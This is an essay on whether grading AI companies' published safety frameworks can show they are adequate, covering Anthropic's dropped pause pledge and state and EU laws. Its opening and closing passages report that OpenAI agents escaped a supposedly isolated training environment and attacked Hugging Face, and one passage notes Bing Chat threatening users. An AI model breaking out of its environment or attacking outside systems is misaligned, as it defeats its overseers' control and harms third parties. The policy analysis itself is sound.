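In September 2026, after its agents had broken into outside systems, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs could continue. The requirement would cover models that a company does not plan to release, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

A safety case for a training run is harder to write because the model changes during the run. A company can't rely on tests of the finished model, and tests of an unfinished one soon go out of date. It could instead argue that the model can't reach anything outside its test environment, whatever it learns to do. OpenAI believed this about its own environment in July, and a safety case written at the time would probably have included it as an assumption.

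A reviewer might still have caught the error, since one of OpenAI's teams already knew that an agent had found a way to reach the internet. If the reviewer had asked for evidence that the environment was isolated, and could question that team, they would have had a good chance of learning this before the attack. A reviewer who saw only the finished safety case would probably have had to take the isolation on trust. Even a reviewer who learned of the problem would have needed the power to stop the run, or access to someone who had that power and wasn't responsible for getting the model finished.

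## Can any grading of the document alone show adequacy?

Few graders have METR's access to a developer's staff and test results. Most have only the published text, and there is a simple argument that no reading of it can show that a framework is adequate.

The argument starts from the premise that the risk depends on how capable the models are, how well the safeguards work, who tries to get around them and how the company behaves. The wording of a policy doesn't settle any of these. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether somebody can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards the developer puts in place and how it tests them.

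Two companies could therefore publish identical frameworks and run very different risks. Someone grading only the documents would have to give both the same grade, even if one company's risk was acceptable and the other's wasn't. A better rubric wouldn't help, because the difference isn't in the text.

Judging a framework's adequacy means assuming that the company follows it, so rule-breaking is a separate problem. But a company that follows its rules must still make decisions, such as how hard to test a model or when a safeguard is good enough, and two companies with the same rules can decide differently.

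Any two developers could realistically end up with identical frameworks by filling in METR's template in the same way. One company's framework can also stay the same while the risk from its models changes. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 was still in force in September 2026, when the company rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. A grade based on the text would have been the same on both dates, although the models had become much more dangerous.

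Companies also write frameworks for models that don't exist yet. Anthropic describes its policy as an attempt to deal with risks that aren't yet present. When it published the first version in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher safety levels largely undefined, because it was hard to specify the right ones for models several generations away. Neither Anthropic nor a grader could have judged in 2023 whether those safeguards would be sufficient.

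### Rules that are safe by definition

The argument has an exception, because some rules would keep the risk acceptable whatever the facts were. A company that promised never to build a frontier model would have an adequate framework. So would a company that promised not to train one until someone had formally verified that it was safe, a possibility Alaga and colleagues raised.

A less drastic rule might be to release a model only if its risk of causing a catastrophe is below one in a million per year. If that risk is acceptable, any company that follows the rule will release only models with acceptable risk, however capable they are.

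But the company has to estimate the risk before it can follow the rule. Two companies could adopt this rule and sincerely believe they were following it, while one of them underestimated its risk a thousandfold. A reader would learn what both companies were aiming for, but not whether either could tell when it had failed. OpenAI's requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk has the same weakness and also lacks a number.

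### What a reader can rule out

Reading a framework is more useful for showing that it is inadequate than for showing that it is adequate. If a fire plan shows no exit from the top floor, an inspector can reject it without measuring any doors. One missing essential is enough to make a framework inadequate, but even a long list of what it contains can't prove that nothing essential is missing.

The best examples concern loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave measures against it a median score of 6%, the lowest for any kind of safeguard. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches", and a reader doesn't need test results to see that a research programme isn't a safeguard. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but gave no plan for it. OpenAI described what a safe model would be like, for instance one that couldn't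 carry out tasks autonomously, but not how it would make sure that its models were safe.

A gap like this is decisive only if the framework lets the company go ahead anyway. If a company has no safeguard against a danger but promises to stop before its models become that dangerous, following the framework could still keep people safe.

Leaving out a danger also matters only if the company's models could pose it. Cohere, for example, left autonomous models out of its framework. If its models can't do much on their own, that may not matter, but the same omission would be serious at OpenAI. So even judging a framework inadequate requires a rough idea of what the models can do, which the reader may have to get from another source.

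### How much a grade should change a reader's mind

A grade can be evidence of adequacy without being proof. Suppose that 20 out of 100 frameworks are adequate, and that a grader gives a high grade to 90% of the adequate ones and 60% of the inadequate ones:

| | High grade | Low grade | All frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Inadequate | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Chance that a framework is adequate | 27% | 6% | 20% |

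Before seeing a grade, a reader should think that a framework has a 20% chance of being adequate. A high grade raises this only to 27%, because adequate frameworks get high grades only one and a half times as often as inadequate ones. A low grade is stronger evidence and cuts the chance to 6%, because inadequate frameworks get low grades four times as often as adequate ones.

A framework with a high grade would be more likely than not to be adequate only if the grader gave high grades to fewer than 22.5% of inadequate frameworks. For the reader to be 90% confident that the framework is adequate, that share would have to be 2.5%.

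These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To measure them, someone would first have to find out which frameworks were adequate. The comparison of grades with jailbreak costs also covers only four companies.

The example also assumes that adequate safeguards usually come with a well-written document. But a company with strong internal practices may publish a sparse one, and SaferAI notes that outsiders can't recognise such a company without independent audits. Here, a company counts as adequate if its real rules are adequate, including any it hasn't published. The table below shows what happens if careful companies often write little, so that fewer of the adequate companies get high grades, while 60% of the inadequate ones still do.

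| Share of adequate companies with a high grade | Chance of adequacy after a high grade | Chance of adequacy after a low grade |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 6% |
| 70% | 23% | 16% |
| 50% | 17% | 24% |

In the last row, a high grade slightly lowers the chance that a framework is adequate. That case is extreme, but even in the middle row a high grade is weak evidence of adequacy. The evidence also weakens when companies write to the rubric. If 90% of adequate frameworks and 85% of inadequate ones got a high grade, a high grade would raise the chance of adequacy only from 20% to 21%.

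Adding more graders probably wouldn't solve this, because graders who all read the same text will tend to make the same mistakes. Ten high grades would raise the chance of adequacy to about 94% if the graders were as accurate as the one in the first example and made their mistakes independently, but an inadequate framework persuasive enough to fool one grader will probably fool most of the others. A reader would usually learn more from a test of the safeguards than from another opinion about the document.

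### Putting the evidence in the document

A company could also publish its evidence in its framework. For example, it might report that its filter stopped 1,498 of 1,500 test attacks and describe how it ran the tests. A company whose filter stopped only 1,200 couldn't honestly publish the same document. If two companies published identical documents, that would be some evidence that their safeguards were similarly good.

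This makes the document much more informative, but the grader then has to judge test results, as an evidence reviewer does, and needs the expertise to spot a bad test. The grader also has to trust the company to report its results honestly.

Evidence also goes out of date. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models posed a biological risk, because quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A framework governs future models, so any test results in it come from earlier ones.

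Evidence about a company's methods might stay useful for longer. If a company published how often its tests had missed model abilities that users later discovered, a grader could estimate how likely those tests were to miss the next one.

### The practical case for grading

Defenders of procedural grading don't need to claim that a grade proves adequacy. Alaga and colleagues give four practical reasons to judge frameworks:

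- Graders can find shortcomings for companies to fix, as peer reviewers do in science.
- Companies that want to look responsible may compete for better grades.
- Regulators may one day have to assess frameworks, and learning how will take time.
- Most of the public lacks the expertise to check a company's claims about safety.

The first of these has the most support. SaferAI found, for instance, that none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A grader can see that this matters without knowing the residual risk, because favourable reports are less reassuring if the company can suppress critical ones.

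Comparing frameworks also makes it harder for companies to claim that a commitment is impractical. At OpenAI, a board committee can review management's decisions and the board can reverse them, but nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for this kind of oversight. Those nine could have good reasons for organising themselves differently, but they can't easily argue that no AI company could work this way.

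Graders who compare versions can also catch promises that have become weaker. Google DeepMind once named three councils that might oversee its decisions, then replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". In its draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the later version it said only that it "may" do so. SaferAI cautions that a company can simplify its document while improving what it does in practice, so a weaker promise isn't proof of weaker safeguards, though it is a good reason to ask the company what changed.

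The benefit to regulators depends on what they will have to judge. Alaga and colleagues point out that a law might require a specific safety framework, or it might require companies to keep risk acceptable and let them choose the method. Practice at grading documents would prepare regulators well for the first kind of law, but for the second they would also need practice at judging evidence about models and safeguards.

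Alaga and colleagues warn that a framework with weak evidence behind it can create a false sense of security. A high grade meant to inform the public could add to this if readers took it as a judgment of the risk.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause pledge is a good test of what graders can learn from a document. Anthropic wrote in the original policy that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic later described the policy as a public promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Taken literally, that rule would be adequate by definition if Anthropic followed it.

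The policy also had an escape clause, which GovAI traces through its versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, under a clause in a footnote, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

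Version 3.0 removed the pledge. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- It had found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, so reaching one didn't give it a strong case for persuading governments and other companies to act.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

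Anthropic could have kept its pledge to pause by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. But the rejected version might well have scored better on a checklist than the one Anthropic chose, since it would have had both the pledge and a full set of defined safeguards.

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, initially reacted badly to the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that admitting to such a risk in a published report would get much less attention than a pause. They became more positive after studying the new risk reports and safety roadmap. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't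 honor.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were divided too, though their average grade for Anthropic's framework rose. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change, and reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pause commitments.

Version 3.0 gives outsiders more information, so a grader could reasonably raise its marks for transparency. It should lose marks for adequacy, because Anthropic could now follow the policy exactly and still release a model whose risk it considered unacceptable. The old policy also allowed this if competitors were careless, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. A single grade for the whole framework can't show that it improved in one respect and got worse in the other.

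Readers could have learned a lot from the text alone in this episode. Anyone who compared the two versions could see that the pledge was gone, and anyone who had read the footnote knew that it had always been conditional. Some people relied instead on what Anthropic's staff told them, which was a worse guide than the footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, where the piece also appeared, replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

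The text was less useful for predicting what Anthropic would do. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed early training of its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

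A grader who had read only the February policy would have had little reason to expect the delay. But the delay doesn't show that the pledge was unnecessary, because Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and it can resume whenever it likes. A firm pledge would have given outsiders a standard to hold it to. The delay also doesn't show whether six weeks is long enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

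Anthropic's safety roadmap is another case of a weak commitment followed by real work. The roadmap's goals aren't binding, so a strict grader might give them little credit. One goal was to build an internal method that found at least as many ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October. Anthropic judged its own success, but the goal was specific enough for an outsider with access to check.

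The dropped pledge may also make every framework less informative. If a company can remove a promise when it becomes hard to keep, a grader should put less weight on how strongly the company has worded it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded AI companies' safety promises were worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, since Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better filters before it activated stronger protections in May 2025.

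### Whether grades have changed any framework

The hope that companies will compete for better grades is the hardest part of the practical case to support. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* claims that companies often respond to public evaluation, but none of the four works it cites for this is about AI companies. One, presumably cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents.

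Developments since graders started publishing have not been encouraging. SaferAI released its first ratings in 2024. While it was preparing the next set, xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks and weakened some of their commitments. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic restore its pledge, but this had not led to a new version of the policy by November.

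Some frameworks have improved, but the legal deadlines that approached in 2026 are at least as likely an explanation as grading. Companies also copy one another. Anthropic says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, before anyone had published a detailed rubric.

Anthropic's new rules on outside review are the most suggestive case of grades influencing a framework. In December 2025, SaferAI gave the company 0% for protecting outside evaluators' reports from interference. Two months later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework provided for public reviews by outside experts in certain circumstances. But METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports for months, and Anthropic's long explanation of the new version doesn't mention any grades. SaferAI clearly influenced G42's framework, but by helping to write it.

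It may be too early to tell, since SaferAI published its detailed suggestions only in December 2025. Researchers could now check whether companies fix the gaps that SaferAI identified more often than similar gaps that no grader mentioned. They would need to leave out changes the law requires, because companies would have to make them whatever their grade.

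## Do laws require sound procedure or sufficient safety?

Legal deadlines have probably changed more frameworks than grades have. Three American states have passed laws that make the largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it. None of these laws lets an official reject a framework because it leaves too much risk. New York enacted a stronger law in 2025 but replaced it about three months later. The European Union comes closest to testing whether a framework is adequate, although the developer applies the test first.

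| Law | Must developers publish a framework and follow it? | Can anyone rule that the framework is not enough? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as first enacted | Yes | In effect, because it banned releases that created an unreasonable risk | Up to $10 million, then up to $30 million for later violations; court orders |
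| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes, from January 2027 | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from January 2028 | No, though an auditor checks compliance | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU, Code of Practice | Signatories must have one and follow it, but needn't publish all of it | Possibly the European Commission | Demands for information or access to models; recalls |

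### California's duty to keep your own rules

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer of such a model must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer with less revenue doesn't need a framework, however dangerous its model is, but must publish some basic facts about each release.

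The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. One is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself. This is the closest SB 53 comes to an adequacy test, but the company only has to describe its review and then carry it out. A framework that let the chief executive decide whether the safeguards are adequate would apparently comply, even if the chief executive's standards were very low.

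California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company publishes no framework, violates the one it has, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the framework rules cover. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

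The hypothetical Firm B has safeguards that stop only 80% of attempts to use its model for a mass-casualty attack. If the firm keeps the promises in its framework and is honest about it, the attorney general has no obvious case, even though the model would contribute to a successful attack about once every two and a half years.

The wording of a company's own framework might let the attorney general challenge the adequacy of its safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a company with a rule like this released a model with weak safeguards, the attorney general could argue that it had broken its own framework. A court would then have to decide what "sufficiently" meant, which would be very close to ruling on adequacy.

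But companies can close this route by rewriting their frameworks, which SB 53 allows as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives them a reason to do so, since they could now be penalized for breaking any definite promise. Vague promises score worse on most rubrics, but they make a penalty under SB 53 less likely.

### What New York took out

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature passed in June 2025, included an adequacy test. It barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain routes such as a biological weapon. Developers also had to put appropriate safeguards in place. The act defined the document they had to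 publish as one describing protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk" if they worked as planned, so a clear description of weak protections wouldn't have qualified.

Under this version, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop Firm B's release, on the grounds that an expected 0.4 successful attacks a year was unreasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls her proposed amendments a complete rewrite and reports that legislative leaders strengthened them somewhat. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New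 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original was due to take effect 90 days after she signed it, around 19 March, so its ban may have been in force for about a week.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), largely follows California's law. It contains neither the ban nor the power to seek a court order against a release.

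Hochul had a point about specificity, because "unreasonable" does not set a number. In an earlier example, experts disagreed about attackers, and the blocking rate that safeguards needed ranged from 50% to 99.995% as a result. A company could spend heavily on safety and still not know whether a court would consider its model legal. But negligence law holds doctors and car makers to a standard of reasonable care without giving a number. Judges in those fields have many earlier cases to rely on, while in AI they would have had none. They could still have ruled on clear cases, such as a company whose safeguards were too weak on anybody's estimates, but the rewrite removed that option too.

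New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office might be able to make developers publish evidence that their safeguards work, which would help outsiders judge whether a framework is adequate. But the law does not let the office reject a framework.

Developers also have some freedom over which dangers to cover. All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Michael Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, said these words let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial. SaferAI found that none of the twelve companies it graded had a process for discovering entirely new kinds of risk, and a company can easily call a risk unforeseeable if nobody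 has looked for it.

### What an Illinois auditor certifies

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. Some descriptions of its law make the audit sound like a test of safety. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that companies will have to prove their most powerful systems are safe before the public can use them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditors will examine the risks of models and the measures against them.

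The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* asks for less than either. Once a year, the auditor has to report:

- whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and disclosure
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the developer could improve its compliance
- how good the developer's internal controls are, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority

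The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results, explain the methods, and disclose conflicts of interest, but doesn't have to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise describes the requirement as an audit of compliance and internal controls.

One passage in the Illinois law, however, suggests a broader audit. The state will accept compliance with certain federal rules instead of its own if those rules include equivalent audits, which the passage describes as audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Some of the drafters may have had this broader audit in mind, but the list of what the report must contain doesn't reflect it.

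The terms of the audit are good in other respects. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer has to publish the report within 30 days, with only certain redactions, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October 2026 review altogether.

While the bill was before the legislature, critics doubted that auditors could do the job. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Senator John Curran saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators then added qualification requirements, and the final law requires experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

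This objection would apply more strongly to reviewing whether the safeguards were good enough, but even checking compliance can involve judgement. Suppose a framework promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk. An auditor could examine the safeguards and decide whether they do, or check only that the right committee met and declared them sufficient. The law doesn't specify which, and an auditor who wanted to avoid a dispute with the client would probably choose the second.

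California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped them. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of California's law would have required one every year from 2030. That audit would also have checked only whether the developer had substantially complied with its own document. New York's bill, as first introduced, would have had auditors verify compliance, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

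### Europe's acceptance test

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. Companies can meet these duties by voluntarily following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). A company that doesn't sign the code can show by other means that it complies.

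Companies that sign the Code make a commitment that no American state requires. Under Commitment 4 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), they set criteria for accepting systemic risk, determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to keep developing, selling or using it. Under Commitment 5, their safeguards must ensure that the risks are acceptable. A company could therefore follow every process in its framework and still break the Code if its safeguards were too weak by its own criteria.

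The weakness is that the company writes its own criteria. Firm B could declare that it accepts one successful attack every two years, and its model would pass. Outsiders may not be able to see the criteria, as with xAI's framework of June 2026.

Much therefore depends on whether the European Commission will reject criteria that are too lax. It has broader powers than the American regulators. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission would struggle to justify recalling a model for safety reasons without first judging its risk too high.

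The Commission may also have better evidence to work with. The Code requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model itself, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is troubling because qualified evaluators may be hardest to find for the newest and least understood dangers.

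### The case for regulating process first

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give a reason to start with laws like California's. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases was substantive, but most of what replaced it is process regulation.

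A law that required developers to commission an independent risk assessment and publish it would count as process regulation, yet it would produce the evidence needed to judge adequacy. The distinction between process regulation and other regulation therefore isn't quite the same as the one between procedure and adequacy.

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that too little is known about the risks. Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports that he shared the bill's goals but opposed a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They argue that it is also a reason to adopt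 process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing knowledge.

They don't expect the knowledge to appear on its own. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead when the danger is a rare disaster. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

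Mistakes also do less harm under process rules. If a threshold based on computing power covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a release ban on the same model deprives the public of a useful product.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. SB 53 meets at least six of them in some form: internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures, public documentation, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Two of the 15 are meant to keep the documents from becoming a formality: giving the public and the authorities access to them, and letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, so that a company with unusually weak practices would have to explain itself. None of the three state laws provides for such comparisons, and neither did any of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues reviewed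 in February 2025.

The argument also depends on somebody acting on what the documents reveal. New York will publish yearly reports from 2028, and Illinois from 2029, that can recommend changes to their laws. But the RAISE Act will take effect almost 22 months after its introduction in March 2025. At that pace, a problem discovered in early 2028 might not lead to a new rule until about the end of 2029, and by then companies could have rewritten their frameworks several times.

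Casper and colleagues also respond to the objection that developers may find the rules burdensome, noting that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. Another objection is that the rules may lead to stricter ones later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information.

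### Whether a compliant framework becomes a shield

A more serious worry is that process laws could protect the companies they regulate. After an accident, Firm B could tell a court that it had published a framework, followed it and passed its audit, and had therefore done everything the law required.

None of the three state laws gives a compliant developer immunity. Each preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so victims could still sue for negligence. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. That evidence could still be persuasive, particularly if jurors took an auditor's certificate to mean that the model was safe. Victims couldn't sue for a breach of the New York or Illinois law itself, because both expressly give private parties no right to do so. Under New York's law, developers also remain free to argue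 that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

A published framework can also hurt a company in court. Victims' lawyers could point to a promise the company broke, or to a competitor that had promised more. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may find the document. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* as a case where a company's internal communications about risk counted against it. Laws that require companies to write down their risk assessments make this advice harder to follow.

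A company therefore benefits most from the legal protection if its framework promises little and it keeps those promises. If it promises a lot and falls short, it faces more legal risk than it would with no framework, even though it may well be safer than a company that promised little and complied.

State laws can also block local regulation of AI developers. SB 53 overrides any local rule made since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A city that thought Firm B's safeguards were too weak couldn't impose its own adequacy test. This spares companies from having to meet different local standards, but it leaves them without an adequacy test unless the state or Congress adopts one.

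The Code of Practice gives companies a more explicit benefit, since it is meant to help them show that they comply with the AI Act. This is less worrying than legal protection based on procedure alone, because signatories must also determine that the risk is acceptable. But the difference will be small if the Commission never questions the criteria they use to decide this.

As of December 2026, no court or regulator seems to have published a ruling, fine or formal finding on the adequacy of a framework under any of these laws. This is unsurprising, because the framework duties in New York and Illinois hadn't begun, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and California's attorney general has no power to make such a finding.

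The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, shows what the limits of California's law could mean in practice. If OpenAI's security fell short of what its framework required, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the framework may have allowed the reduced safeguards that OpenAI was using, in which case SB 53 gives the attorney general no way to argue that the framework should have required more.
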